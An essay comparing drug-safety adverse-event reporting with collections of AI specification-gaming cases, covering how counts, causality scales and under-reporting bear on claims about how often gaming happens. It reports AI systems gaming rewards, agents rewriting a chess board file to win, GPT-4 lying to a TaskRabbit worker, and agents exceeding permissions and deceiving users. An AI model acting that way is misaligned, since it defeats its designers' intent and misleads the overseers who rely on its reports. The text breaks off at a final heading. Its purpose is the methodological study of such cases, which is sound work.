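# Drug-safety reporting as a model for collections of AI gaming cases

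## Drug-safety reports and collections of AI gaming cases

Pharmacovigilance is the detection, assessment and prevention of harms from medicines, mainly after the medicines go on sale. Much of it relies on spontaneous reports, which are unsolicited accounts of suspected harms from people who happened to notice them. Regulators have gathered these reports since the 1960s. The reports are useful for flagging previously unknown harms, but they are a poor guide to how many patients are affected.

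Some collections of AI cases have the same form as collections of drug-safety reports. They record specification gaming, in which an AI system satisfies the literal objective its designers set without achieving what they intended. People send in the examples that struck them, and nobody counts the times a system did the task as intended. Such a collection proves that gaming happens, but it is harder to say whether it could ever support a claim about how often. Drug-safety specialists have worked for decades on a similar question about their own reports.

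### How a drug-safety report comes about

The international system for reporting drug harms grew out of the thalidomide disaster, in which a sedative caused severe birth defects before doctors made the connection. In response, the World Health Organization (WHO) set up a programme in 1968 through which countries share individual case reports, according to *Artificial intelligence in pharmacovigilance* (2025). That paper comes from the Council for International Organizations of Medical Sciences (CIOMS), which writes guidance for the field.

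According to Lakhan (2026), in *Early Evaluation of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) Adverse Event Monitoring*, trials before approval miss rare or delayed harms because they enrol few people, follow them for a short time and exclude many of the patients who will later take the drug. If a drug causes liver failure in 1 patient in 10,000 and a trial gives it to 3,000 people, the chance that nobody in the trial suffers liver failure is 0.9999 to the power 3,000, or about 74%. Once a million people take the drug, about 100 of them will suffer liver failure, but they will be scattered among doctors who mostly see one case or none.

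One of those doctors, the patient, a relative or the manufacturer may suspect the drug and report it. A company that learns of a possible case checks for four elements, which Ball and Dal Pan (2022), in *“Artificial Intelligence” for Pharmacovigilance*, list as "an identifiable reporter, an identifiable patient, an adverse reaction, and a suspect product". If all four are present, the company must send a report to the regulator. Its staff also decide whether the reaction was serious and whether the drug's label already mentions it, and they ask the reporter for missing details. The reporter needs only a suspicion. Experts judge afterwards whether the drug was responsible, sometimes using formal causality scales.

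Reporting is therefore voluntary for the public and compulsory for companies. Ball and Dal Pan put the yearly number of US reports at nearly two million from industry and several hundred thousand sent directly by the public to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US medicines regulator. The law can require a company to pass on what it hears, but the company may never hear about a headache if the patient doesn't connect it with a pill. The rules for vaccines are somewhat stricter. According to *About the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS)*, a page by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), anyone may report, but healthcare providers and manufacturers must report certain events.

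Analysts then search the accumulated reports for signals, which are patterns that justify investigation but do not establish a risk. A cluster of liver failures in young patients on one new drug would be a signal, and investigators would turn to other evidence, such as a study of medical records.

### The databases and their size

In March 2026 the FDA launched the Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS), a single platform to replace its drug database, the Adverse Event Reporting System (FAERS), and several sister databases. Together, the older databases had handled about 6 million reports a year on products including vaccines and pet food. Lakhan exported the drug totals on launch day and found 32,815,201 reports, of which 8.8% involved a death. AEMS attributes 48.8% of the reports to health professionals, a category that includes manufacturers' reports, and 48.0% to consumers. Many reports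 lack detail, and 38.5% omit the patient's age.

Reports on vaccines go to VAERS (described on the CDC page), which the FDA and CDC have run together since 1990. Simantini Singh Deo, writing for a trade site, puts its total above two million. Fiscus (2026), in *The FDA’s New Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS) Database*, notes that AEMS now displays VAERS data but that people still report to VAERS in the same way. In the United Kingdom, patients and health professionals report suspected side effects to the national regulator through the Yellow Card scheme. The European Union's medicines agency, EMA, runs EudraVigilance and counts over 31.2 million reports in it, relating to nearly 17.9 million cases.

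The largest collection is VigiBase, the WHO's global database, to which national systems forward their reports. Uppsala Monitoring Centre's *The global medicines safety database* gives its size as more than 40 million reports in February 2025. The current text of *A Scalable Predictive Modelling Approach to Identifying Duplicate Adverse Event Reports* (2025) gives 44 million from 160 countries in January 2026. These totals overlap, so adding them would count many patients twice.

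Even a large collection of reports does not show how often a harm occurs. In Lakhan's ranking of products by number of reports, Humira, an injected drug for arthritis and related conditions, comes first with 662,612, while aspirin, which far more people take, has 492,061. Humira's patients are sicker, see specialists and take a branded product whose maker must pass on every case it hears of. Any of these differences could put Humira ahead even if it is not the more dangerous drug. Before using the AEMS dashboard, people must acknowledge a notice, quoted by Fiscus, that the dashboard's data alone cannot establish event rates, track changes in them or compare products. CDC's notes on the public VAERS data include a similar caution about the number of reports.

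### Specification gaming and three ways of collecting it

*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the idea with a simulated robot arm that learned by trial and error to earn a numerical reward. The designers wanted the arm to put a red Lego block on top of a blue one, and they rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face when the arm was not touching the block. The arm flipped the red block over, which raised its bottom face and earned the reward without stacking anything. People also call this reward hacking when the objective is a training reward, as it was here, or a test score.

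A gaming case is one described occurrence of this kind, and cases reach the public record by three main routes.

Victoria Krakovna, a researcher at the AI company DeepMind and the lead author of that article, keeps a curated list of gaming cases. She published it in April 2018 with 30 examples, most of them from lists that other researchers had already made, and added a form through which anyone could submit more. By April 2020 it held around 60. For a case to get onto the list, somebody has to run an experiment, notice that the system did something odd, and describe it in a paper, a blog post or a talk. Then somebody has to think of the list and submit the case, and Krakovna has to judge that it is gaming and not just a surprising or mediocre solution. Krakovna and colleagues place unexpected solutions on a spectrum, with the flipped block at one end and a celebrated move by the Go program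 AlphaGo at the other, and they concede that they have no objective way to tell the two kinds apart.

The list shows well how varied gaming is, and fifty different loopholes look harder to close than one. But because its cases are selected for variety, the list is a poor sample of the gaming that occurs. A curator has little reason to add a tenth case of a robot flipping a block, and the person who saw it has little reason to submit it.

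The AI Incident Database (AIID) draws on press coverage. Anyone can submit an incident, and editors review submissions before publication. In *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*, Agarwal and Nene (2025) submitted an incident to learn the procedure and analysed the 657 incidents that AIID held on 5 May 2024. Four named people had submitted about half of them. The most frequent source was the *Guardian*, followed by *The Verge* and the *New York Times*. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a similar monitor that also aggregates news reports but did not accept open submissions when Agarwal and Nene wrote.

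AIID defines an incident as an alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment in which an AI system is implicated. The Lego arm would not qualify, and neither would a coding assistant that rigged a test if its user noticed and lost only ten minutes. A news-based database includes gaming only when it causes harm or near harm and a journalist hears about it.

The remaining route is to collect user posts that nobody has submitted as cases. Researchers search a social platform, as they have done on X, for public posts in which users describe or show an AI system misbehaving, then filter the results and classify what is left. A case enters if the user noticed the behaviour, thought it worth posting, used words that the search picks up, and gave enough detail for a person or a program to recognise gaming. This route covers many more users than a curator who relies on submissions,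 but what it finds depends heavily on what people on the platform are discussing that month.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which California's governor had requested, recommends "adverse event reporting", a medical term, for AI systems after release, on the ground that even perfectly designed safety policies will not prevent every serious harm. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) lists pharmacovigilance, aviation and nuclear power among the fields in which systematic monitoring has improved safety, and takes its own method from epidemiology. Both works are about harms to people, so applying the comparison to gaming, which often harms nobody, extends it. Getting cases reported is also a larger problem for gaming, because there is often no injured person with a reason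 to complain.

### What a count of reports consists of

Three quantities determine how many reports a collection receives. Exposure is the number of occasions on which the event could have happened, such as doses taken or tasks attempted. Incidence is the share of those occasions on which it did happen. Reporting probability is the chance that an event that happened is noticed, reported and entered in the collection. Exposure times incidence gives the number of events, and reporting probability gives the fraction of them that arrives:

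reports = exposure × incidence × reporting probability

The table uses invented numbers to show how this affects a trend. In the starting year, users give an AI system 100,000 tasks, it games 0.1% of them, and one gaming event in ten reaches the collection, which makes 10 reports. Each later row has 50 reports.

| | Tasks attempted | Incidence | Events | Reporting probability | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
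| Starting year | 100,000 | 0.1% | 100 | 10% | 10 |
| Five times the use | 500,000 | 0.1% | 500 | 10% | 50 |
| Five times the gaming per task | 100,000 | 0.5% | 500 | 10% | 50 |
| Five times the reporting | 100,000 | 0.1% | 100 | 50% | 50 |
| Ten times the use, half the gaming per task | 1,000,000 | 0.05% | 500 | 10% | 50 |

Someone who sees only the last column cannot tell these years apart. In the row with more reporting, the only change is that people have begun to send cases in. In the bottom row, the system behaves better, but the count still rises fivefold.

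Mengesha and colleagues write that raw counts of AI incidents from any source mix at least three things: how likely incidents are to be observed and reported, how widely AI is deployed, and how often harm occurs per unit of exposure. They give the example of the OECD monitor, whose monthly counts have been climbing while press attention and the use of AI have also grown. Counts of drug reports are ambiguous in the same way. Yearly reports to FAERS nearly doubled between 2014 and 2022, from about 1.2 million to about 2.36 million. Lakhan suggests that the likely causes are wider use of medicines, tighter duties on manufacturers, easier electronic filing and greater awareness. Wider use increases exposure, while the other changes make reporting more likely, and Lakhan warns against concluding from the rise in reports that adverse reactions have become more frequent.

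The equation holds exactly only if every report describes one real event and every event appears once. Real collections break both conditions. A drug report may describe a coincidence, and several reports may concern one patient, which is partly why EudraVigilance has so many more reports than cases. In AI databases, one entry can also cover many events. Mengesha and colleagues searched AIID for cases in which a chatbot encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it, among US users who had sought support. They found two entries for 2024, each about one person, and twelve for 2025, which they estimated covered between 10,014 and 110,025 harms. Three of the twelve were reports of safety tests, and three were composite narratives about many people. Entries rose sixfold and estimated harms at least five-thousandfold, but neither increase measures how chatbots changed.

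Their remedy starts with asking analysts to word the question as "Among [S] that [O], how many [R] per [T]?", which states who or what is at risk, what exposes them, which event to count and over what period. For gaming, an analyst could ask, "Among coding tasks that users gave to a particular model, in how many did it alter the tests instead of fixing the program, per month?" The phrase before the comma describes the exposure, which makes it obvious that a list of cases lacks the total number of such tasks.

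The Scientist's *The FDA's New Adverse Event Dashboard* explains that insurers, pharmacy benefit managers and health systems each hold only part of the US records of drug use. Outsiders are in a worse position with AI. Mengesha and colleagues observe that for most kinds of AI harm, data on deployment and use either do not exist or are not public. A developer may well know how many tasks its model attempted last month, but the person who keeps a list of gaming cases does not have that figure.

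Reporting probability is even harder to estimate, since it depends on events that nobody recorded. It is the product of several probabilities. If experimenters notice half of the gaming that occurs, describe a tenth of what they notice in public, and a fifth of those descriptions reach the list, then the list receives 1% of events. These fractions can differ between kinds of gaming. For example, people may be more likely to share a case that makes a good video, such as a boat circling a lagoon to collect points, than a case where a model learns to exploit a quirk in a scoring formula.

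Krakovna and colleagues wrote in 2020 that such behaviours "are common" and, in the same sentence, that they had collected around 60 examples. They may well have been right, but 60 examples alone cannot show that the behaviours are common. Incidence equals the number of reports divided by the product of exposure and reporting probability. If researchers had made a million training runs in which gaming was possible, and 1% of gaming events reached the list, 60 cases would imply gaming in 0.6% of runs. With 100,000 runs and a reporting probability of 0.1%, they would imply gaming in 60%.

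## What a single case can establish

Both estimates assume that all 60 cases really were gaming. Drug-safety assessors cannot assume that the drug caused every reported event, because people who take medicines are often already ill and would have had some of their rashes and headaches anyway. So they ask whether the drug caused the event in each report. The same question applies to a gaming case. The system may have behaved oddly because the flawed objective rewarded that behavior, or for some other reason.

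### How assessors judge a drug report

Assessors first check whether the event began after the patient took the drug, whether it faded if the patient stopped taking it (dechallenge), and whether it came back if the patient took it again (rechallenge). A reaction that comes and goes with the drug is hard to explain as coincidence, but doctors can rarely justify giving a patient more of a drug that may have harmed them.

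The Naranjo scale scores these checks using ten questions, shortened here from LiverTox, a US National Institutes of Health reference work on drug-induced liver injury. An answer of "Don't know" always scores 0.

| Question | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|
| Do earlier reports establish this reaction? | +1 | 0 |
| Did the event begin after the patient took the drug? | +2 | −1 |
| Did it improve when the patient stopped the drug or received an antidote? | +1 | 0 |
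| Did it return when the patient took the drug again? | +2 | −1 |
| Could something else have caused it? | −1 | +2 |
| Did it return when the patient took a placebo? | −1 | +1 |
| Did tests find toxic levels of the drug in the body? | +1 | 0 |
| Did its severity follow the dose? | +1 | 0 |
| Had the patient reacted to this or a similar drug before? | +1 | 0 |
| Does objective evidence confirm the event? | +1 | 0 |

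A total of 9 or more makes the reaction "definite", 5 to 8 "probable", 1 to 4 "possible", and 0 or less "doubtful". Suppose a patient on an antibiotic develops a rash that textbooks list as a reaction to the drug, a nurse records it, and it clears when the patient stops the drug. That scores 5. If a virus might also have caused the rash, the total falls to 4, or "possible". If the doctor has ruled out every other cause, it rises to 7. If the rash then returns with a second course, it reaches 9.

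The Naranjo scale was developed in response to disagreement among assessors. In *A method for estimating the probability of adverse drug reactions*, Naranjo, Busto and colleagues (1981) had two physicians and four pharmacists judge 63 suspected reactions without the scale. The raters agreed on only 38% to 63% of them, with a kappa between 0.21 and 0.40, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. LiverTox gives a kappa of 0.64 to 0.71 for raters who used the scale on 63 cases. It also cites a later Spanish study of 225 suspected liver injuries, in which two reviewers who used the scale agreed on 45% of cases, with a kappa of 0.17. There are many other schemes, and the verdict can depend on which one the assessor picks, as Varallo, Planeta and colleagues (2017) note in *Imputation of adverse drug reactions*.

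Missing information limits all of these assessments. *Utilization of the Naranjo scale to evaluate adverse drug reactions* (Murali, Suppes and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 1,676 reactions at a children's hospital in Kansas City. For 88.2% of them, the pharmacists did not know whether the reaction would return if the patient took the drug again. Only 25 reactions (1.5%) were rated definite, and nearly all the others were rated probable or possible. Those middle grades are still useful. *Improving the assessment of adverse drug reactions using the Naranjo Algorithm* (Murayama, Sakuma and colleagues, 2018), a study of hospital inpatients in Japan, found that 94% of suspected reactions scoring 5 or more were real, in the judgment of two physicians.

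The WHO-UMC system, which the Uppsala Monitoring Centre developed with national drug-safety centres, uses written criteria instead of points. The assessor places the report in one of six categories, usually starting from "possible" or "probable" and then trying the next category up or down. A report is "certain" only if the timing and the response to withdrawal are plausible, no disease or other drug can explain the event, and the event is a specific, recognised medical phenomenon. A vague complaint therefore cannot be "certain", even with a positive rechallenge. "Probable" requires only that other causes are unlikely, and "possible" allows that another cause may explain the event equally well. The next category down is "unlikely".

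The other two categories are for reports that assessors cannot judge. A report is "conditional" while assessors wait for more data, and "unassessable" if its information is insufficient or contradictory and nobody can supplement or verify it. According to WHO-UMC's guidance, assessing causality this way can reduce disagreement between assessors, but it cannot prove the connection between a drug and an event.

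### Anecdotes that need no confirmation

Aronson and Hauben (2006) argue in *Anecdotes that provide definitive evidence*, published in the medical journal *BMJ*, that some single reports are enough to prove that a drug caused a harm. Medicine usually ranks anecdotes near the bottom of its hierarchy of evidence and expects larger studies to confirm them. Aronson and Hauben describe four types of case in which confirmation would add nothing to the finding.

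In the first type, the injury consists of the drug itself. Several medicines can crystallise in urine, and a laboratory can show that a patient's kidney stone is made of the medicine. The second type depends on where the injury is or what it looks like, as when a chemotherapy drug leaks from a vein and damages the tissue around it. The third type allows a test that reproduces the injury. To find out whether a drug makes skin sensitive to light, a doctor can apply the drug and an inactive substance to separate patches of skin, then shine ultraviolet light on some patches but not others. The fourth type is infection by a live product, such as the mumps vaccine, where a laboratory can match the organism in the patient to the one in the vial.

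They compare these to a culprit caught at the scene, seen committing the crime, incriminated by a reconstruction, or identified by DNA. Their criteria require a feature of the case that would be very hard to explain without the drug, and do not depend on timing, which the older schemes mostly rely on. Finding the drug is not always enough. Triamterene, a blood-pressure medicine, can settle on an existing kidney stone, so a stone with only a trace of it does not count as definitive.

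Aronson and Hauben limit their claim to the person affected. They write that even for a definitive case, researchers would need independent data "to quantify the risk".

### Rechallenge for software

Most of these tests carry over to AI, and several become much easier. The table applies them to a task in which a system appears to have exploited a flaw in its objective.

| Drug safety | Counterpart for a gaming case | Result that points to gaming |
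|---|---|---|
| Dechallenge | Repair the flaw, change nothing else and run the task again | The behaviour stops |
| Rechallenge | Put the flaw back | The behaviour returns |
| Placebo | Make a change of similar size that leaves the flaw open | The behaviour continues |
| Dose | Raise or lower what the flaw pays | The behaviour becomes more or less common |
| Objective evidence | Read the logs, the altered files and the record of rewards | They show the system using the flaw |

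A language model's behaviour can shift when someone rewords its instructions, so a change that closes the loophole might stop the behaviour for another reason. The placebo row shows whether an irrelevant change of similar size also stops it. If it does, the repair is only weak evidence that the loophole caused the behaviour.

How much work the tests take depends on the system. The robot arm learned to flip the Lego block in training, so it would keep flipping blocks for a while even after researchers fixed the reward. To run a dechallenge, they would have to retrain it with the repaired reward. A language-model agent that exploits a flaw in its current task is easier to test, because researchers can edit the task and rerun the agent within minutes.

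Researchers can also run the same task many times. Suppose an agent exploits a flaw in 9 of 10 runs and in none of 10 runs after the repair. If the repair made no difference, the chance that all nine would fall among the unrepaired runs is about 1 in 17,000. Doctors can't collect that kind of evidence from one patient, and the reruns harm no patient. If the original behaviour did damage, such as deleting a company's files, researchers can rerun the task on a copy. They can therefore prove a gaming case more firmly than doctors can prove most drug reactions.

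A failed rerun is weaker evidence than a successful one. If an agent exploits a flaw in 1 run out of 200, ten reruns have a 95% chance of showing nothing, and researchers would need about 600 to have a 95% chance of seeing the exploit at least once. The Naranjo scale takes off a point when a reaction fails to return, but doing the same to a gaming case after a handful of attempts would be a mistake. Some cases cannot be rerun because the developer has withdrawn or updated the model, or because the user did not keep the instructions that led to the behaviour.

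### A chess game, judged case by case

In one well-known example, researchers prompted language-model agents to play chess against Stockfish, a very strong chess program. Some agents rewrote the stored position of the pieces in their own favour, especially when told they could not win by normal play. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025), a critique by researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports that OpenAI's o3 model attempted this in 74% of games and a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek in 8%. The experimenters also counted some unexpected moves as hacks, reasoning that the agent might be trying to confuse its opponent.

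| Criterion | The agent rewrites the board | The agent plays an unexpected move |
|---|---|---|
| Could something else explain it? | Hardly, since playing legal moves never rewrites the position | Yes, the agent may simply play badly |
| Is the event specific and on record? | Yes, the change shows in the stored position | No, weak players make odd moves all the time |
| Does it follow the "dose"? | Yes, it is more common when the agent hears that normal play cannot win | Unclear |
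| Verdict | Strong evidence even before a repair test | Possible |

The rewritten board is like the kidney stone made of the drug, because in both cases the event itself shows how it came about. Summerfield and colleagues, who are sceptical of much of this literature, accept the claim about o3 but reject the odd moves as evidence.

A repair test would strengthen the case if it left the board file writable, counted only wins by legal moves, and told the agent so. If the agent then plays chess, the loose definition of winning led it to edit the board. Making the file read-only would stop the editing whatever its cause, so it would show nothing about the objective. Researchers should also run the task without the remark about normal play, since an agent might take it as a hint to find another way.

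### What blocks a verdict

The odd chess move shows the most common difficulty, which is that a mistake and a trick can look alike. A coding assistant that reports a finished job when the program still fails may have learned that reports of success earn approval, or it may have misread an error message. Summerfield and colleagues compare the problem to a tennis player who calls an opponent's good serve out. One such call might be an honest error, and only a pattern of them would show cheating. A pattern helps with software too, because mistakes should vary and sometimes lower the system's score, while gaming should keep exploiting the same flaw and fade when someone repairs it.

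Missing context can make a case impossible to assess even when the report is accurate. In 2023, OpenAI reported that, during a test, its model GPT-4 told a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do odd jobs, that it was blind so that the worker would solve a puzzle meant to keep out bots. Summerfield and colleagues point out that the researcher had suggested TaskRabbit and did the browsing, because the model could not use the web. Outsiders have not seen the prompts or the transcript, so they cannot tell whether the researcher also gave hints that encouraged the lie. Under the WHO-UMC scheme, the claim that the model lied of its own accord would be "conditional" if the records might still appear, and otherwise "unassessable".

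Screenshots make the same problem worse. Anyone can fake one, and a genuine one may leave out an earlier message in which the user told the model to cheat or play a villain. Researchers who collect user posts often have only the screenshot. Drug regulators also receive reports they can't assess. Ball and Dal Pan describe an FDA algorithm that separates reports with enough information to judge cause from those without. It scored above 0.80 on a scale where 1 means it sorts every report correctly. Researchers could sort gaming cases the same way, and it would be better to label the unassessable ones than to delete them, because missing details sometimes turn up later.

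### Scheming research and the talking apes

*Lessons from a Chimp* is mainly about scheming, which Summerfield and colleagues define as an AI system covertly and strategically pursuing goals that its developers did not intend. They compare research on scheming to attempts, mostly in the 1970s, to teach apes human language. The most famous ape, a chimpanzee called Washoe, signed "water bird" when she first saw a swan, and many people took this as evidence of real language. Her trainers did not measure how often she produced combinations that meant nothing, so they could not tell how often a meaningful one would occur by chance.

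The psychologist Herbert Terrace was at first enthusiastic about teaching sign language to a chimpanzee he named Nim. He then recorded every interaction between Nim and the trainers, and found that the trainers had unknowingly been prompting the right signs. Nim's longest "sentence" was sixteen signs begging for an orange. Funding for ape-language research collapsed after Terrace published his findings.

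Summerfield and colleagues see the same reliance on striking examples in scheming research, along with too few control conditions and too much talk of what models "want". They cite a study in which a simulated stock trader made illegal trades and lied about them. The study described its single example as "an existence proof" and drew no conclusion about how likely the behaviour was. Later writers often drop such caveats. Summerfield and colleagues therefore recommend that anyone who publishes an example also state how often the behaviour occurred and in what circumstances.

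Some people argue that anecdotes are good enough for those who worry about worst cases. Critics of anecdotal evidence reply that without replication nobody can tell a tendency from a fluke. This is fair, but it supports rerunning the cases more than it counts against anecdotes. Washoe's trainers could not repeat her first sight of a swan, but an AI researcher can restore the same starting conditions as often as needed. After twenty runs with and without the flaw, the example is no longer the kind of anecdote that undermined the ape studies.

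Gaming is also easier to prove than scheming, because logs can show what the system did and whether that served the purpose of the task. Proving scheming also requires showing that the system hid what it was doing and had a strategy, which is a claim about its inner workings. The chess example can be a solid case of gaming without settling whether the system was scheming.

### METR's graded list

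METR, a research organisation that tests the abilities and risks of AI systems, keeps a list that comes closer to a drug-safety case series than most. In June 2026, *Documented AI Agent Incidents* contained 44 incidents in which an AI agent acted clearly against its user's intention. Many are cases of gaming, in which the agent cheated on a test, but the list also includes agents that exceeded their permissions for other reasons.

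METR took 18 of the incidents from its own evaluations, where it could read the transcripts. Another 24 come from public documents, which METR had an AI agent search for individual incidents with enough detail. Of these, 21 are from Anthropic's published reports on its models and 3 are from an OpenAI blog post. Companies shared the remaining two anonymously. METR left out tests designed to provoke bad behaviour.

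METR grades each incident on overreach (how far the agent knowingly went beyond its task) and deception (what it did to avoid detection). Each axis has four tiers, based on how much oversight it would have taken to catch or stop the agent. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 then scores the incident within its tier. Seven of the incidents come from Anthropic's material on that same model, so it would be sensible to add a second grader from another developer. METR counts 25 incidents that involve both overreach and deception, and in 5 the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. None involved an agent effectively disabling monitoring or erasing the evidence from its logs.

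Both axes measure severity, but a collection also needs to record how certain it is that the incident happened as described. Drug safety assesses the two separately, and Murali and colleagues found almost no correlation between the severity of a child's reaction and its Naranjo score. In METR's list, the certainty probably varies with the source. METR can check its own 18 incidents against full transcripts, but it cautions that the public material on the others is often very limited, which makes them harder to grade and interpret.

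METR says its evaluators judged more than 100 solutions to be cheating, and that the 18 are those that seemed most interesting in a quick review. It also says it cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies did not report or did not catch. The list is good evidence of what agents have done, but the share of cases that combine overreach with deception (25 of 44, or 57%) may not match the share in agent misbehaviour overall.

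### What counts as one case

Counting cases requires a case definition, a written statement of the features a report must have. Ball and Dal Pan describe how drug-safety assessors usually write down the clinical features consistent with the harm and compare each report with them. The definition affects the count, so a chess study that includes odd moves will find more hacks than one that counts only rewritten boards. Anyone compiling a list of gaming cases must also decide whether to include failed attempts.

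Mengesha and colleagues separate full matches from partial ones. If an analyst asks about teenagers who died by suicide with a chatbot's help, an adult's death and a teenager's attempt are both partial matches. Many partial matches and few full ones suggest that the definition is too narrow.

Duplicates are the next problem. A patient, a hospital and a manufacturer can all report the same liver failure to a regulator. Similarly, a collection of AI gaming cases can pick up the same boat circling for points from a paper, a video and another list. News-based databases have many duplicates because one event produces many articles. Mengesha and colleagues found 77 entries for 2025 in the OECD's monitor that matched their question about chatbots and self-harm. After they removed duplicates and entries about many people at once, three individual cases remained.

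Composites, the entries that each cover many people, distort counts in the other direction. The composites among AIID's twelve entries for 2025 were a professional association's warning about a chatbot company, a statement by OpenAI about how many of its users show signs of suicidal thinking, and an assessment of harmful chatbot characters on several platforms. The last two account for nearly all of the harms that Mengesha and colleagues estimated for that year. The twelve entries contain only six cases of individual people, so the total for 2025 could be six, twelve or a hundred thousand, depending on whether it counts individual cases, entries or estimated harms.

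A monitor can record research about incidents as an incident. The OECD's *AI Chatbots Increasingly Disobey Instructions and Cause Real-World Harm* (2026) is a single entry about a study by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, which had gathered nearly 700 cases of AI systems ignoring instructions or deceiving users. The entry includes fifteen articles about the study. The monitor automatically labels fourteen as reports of an incident and one as a report of a hazard, meaning a harm that has yet to happen. The study would therefore add one case to a count of entries and fifteen to a count of articles. A count that also drew on the study's own data might add nearly 700 cases and include the study itself as another.

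### From "it happened" to "how often"

A gaming case with a clear definition, full logs and a successful repair test supports the claim that such gaming can happen in the model and under the conditions tested. A case from 2018 does not show that a current model would do the same, although rerunning the task on the current model may settle that.

One proven case also sets a very low minimum for incidence. If users gave a system a million tasks, one proven case means that it gamed at least one task in a million. If nobody knows the number of tasks, the case establishes only that incidence is above zero. Better evidence about that case makes the minimum more certain but no higher.

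Researchers can rerun a task to estimate how often an agent games it, but the result doesn't show how often the agent games tasks in general, because they chose that task because the agent had already gamed it. If the agent exploits a flaw in 9 of 10 reruns, its rate on that task is about 90%. But if that is the only task among 10,000 with a flaw that the agent exploits, it will game about 0.009% of them when it attempts each task once.

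## Cases that are never reported

Rerunning a task can confirm a case that somebody noticed, but it can't recover cases that nobody noticed or that somebody noticed and didn't report. Under-reporting is the share of events that are never reported. If 1,000 patients have a reaction and the regulator learns of 60, under-reporting is 94% and the reporting probability is 6%.

Drug-safety researchers have repeatedly measured the probability that an event is reported, and it varies widely. Dividing a count of reports by a fixed rate, such as 6%, therefore doesn't reliably give the number of events.

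### How much regulators miss

To measure under-reporting, researchers need a second, more thorough count of the same events. They might read all the patient records in a hospital, list the drug reactions they find, and check how many were also reported to the regulator. *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (2006), a systematic review by Hazell and Shakir, covered 37 studies from 12 countries that estimated under-reporting by any method. The median under-reporting rate was 94%, and the middle half of the studies ranged from 82% to 98%.

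If 82% of reactions go unreported, each report represents between 5 and 6 reactions. At 94% it represents about 17, and at 98%, 50. An analyst who picked a figure from the middle half of the studies could be wrong by a factor of nine, and the other half of the studies lie outside that range. The thorough counts are imperfect too, since researchers who read records cannot find a reaction that nobody wrote down.

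The evidence is mixed on whether doctors report serious reactions more reliably than mild ones. In the general-practice studies that allowed a comparison, the median under-reporting rate was 95% for all reactions and 80% for the more serious ones. In hospitals, the median for serious reactions was 95%. In 19 studies that each covered one serious reaction to one drug, it was 85%.

Individual studies differ even more. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings*, a review, cites a Canadian study of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening reaction in which the skin detaches in sheets. Canada had 674 episodes over six years, and its national monitoring programme received reports of 4% of them. The review also cites a study at one Australian centre, where staff had reported 71.6% of 81 patients with severe skin reactions. There were 25 cases for every report in the first study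 and about 1.4 in the second.

### The same vaccine, the same illness, different capture

Researchers can examine underreporting more closely in VAERS, the US vaccine database, because they can compare it with good medical records. Miller, McNeil and colleagues (2020) did this for anaphylaxis and Guillain-Barré syndrome in *The reporting sensitivity of the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS)*. Anaphylaxis is a sudden, severe allergic reaction. In Guillain-Barré syndrome, the immune system attacks the nerves and causes weakness or paralysis, sometimes weeks after the trigger.

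Miller and colleagues took the true rate from the Vaccine Safety Datalink, which links vaccination records to medical records at several US healthcare organisations. They then divided the rate of reports in VAERS by the rate in the Datalink. After the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine, for example, VAERS had 1.31 reports of anaphylaxis per million doses and the Datalink had 5.14 cases per million, so about 25% of cases reached VAERS. The table gives a selection of their results, and its last three rows are older estimates that they cite.

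| Event | Vaccine | Estimated share reaching VAERS |
|---|---|---|
| Anaphylaxis | 2009 pandemic flu | 76% |
| Anaphylaxis | MMR | 25% |
| Anaphylaxis | Seasonal flu | 13% |
| Guillain-Barré | Human papillomavirus (HPV) | 64% |
| Guillain-Barré | 2009 pandemic flu, US military men aged 17 to 44 | 55% |
| Guillain-Barré | 2009 pandemic flu, civilian men aged 17 to 44 | 15% |
| Guillain-Barré | Seasonal flu, 2012–13 | 12% |
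| Polio caused by the vaccine | Oral polio | 68% |
| Intussusception (a bowel blockage in infants) | Rotavirus | 47% |
| Rash | MMR | Under 1% |

A hundred reports would correspond to about 130 events at the highest reporting rate in the table and to more than 10,000 at the lowest. Severity explains much of the gap between polio and a rash. It can't explain why the military and civilian rates differ, since the vaccine and the illness were the same. Miller and colleagues suggest that military policy on reporting to VAERS may explain that difference. They also suggest that the high rate for anaphylaxis after the pandemic vaccine may reflect the authorities' efforts that year to encourage reporting.

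Reporting also depends on whether doctors know about the link. Neurologists and intensive-care doctors treat most patients with Guillain-Barré syndrome, but they don't usually give vaccinations and may never learn that a patient had one some weeks earlier.

Some of these percentages are less certain than they look in a table. The Datalink recorded one case of Guillain-Barré syndrome after the HPV vaccine, in about 2.8 million doses, and one more would have cut the 64% to 32%. The military figure is based on five reports. Miller and colleagues had two VAERS analyses of anaphylaxis after a pneumonia vaccine, which gave 13% and 27%. The lower figure counted only cases that met a clinical definition or had a physician's diagnosis, while the higher figure counted every report that matched the search terms. The years also differed slightly, but the looser case definition probably accounts for much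 of the gap.

A comparison between two products can be distorted when a larger share of cases is reported for one than for the other. For *Incidence of Guillain–Barré Syndrome Following COVID-19 Vaccination and SARS-CoV-2 Infection*, Correcher-Martínez, Viciedo-Mata and colleagues (2026) searched health records in the Spanish region of Valencia and found 69 people who developed the syndrome within 42 days of a Covid vaccination. The regional drug-safety centre had usable reports of 19, or 28%. Reports covered 61% of cases after the adenoviral vaccines made by AstraZeneca and Janssen, but 16% of cases after the mRNA vaccines made by Pfizer–BioNTech and Moderna.

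The records show that the syndrome was 2.8 times as common per dose after the adenoviral vaccines. Dividing the number of reports by the number of doses would have given a ratio of about 11, which is in the right direction but about four times too high. This is probably because regulators had added the syndrome to the adenoviral vaccines' product information as a possible rare side effect, so doctors were looking for it. Similarly, users may be quicker to notice and report cheating by an AI model that has a reputation for it.

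### Why people do not report

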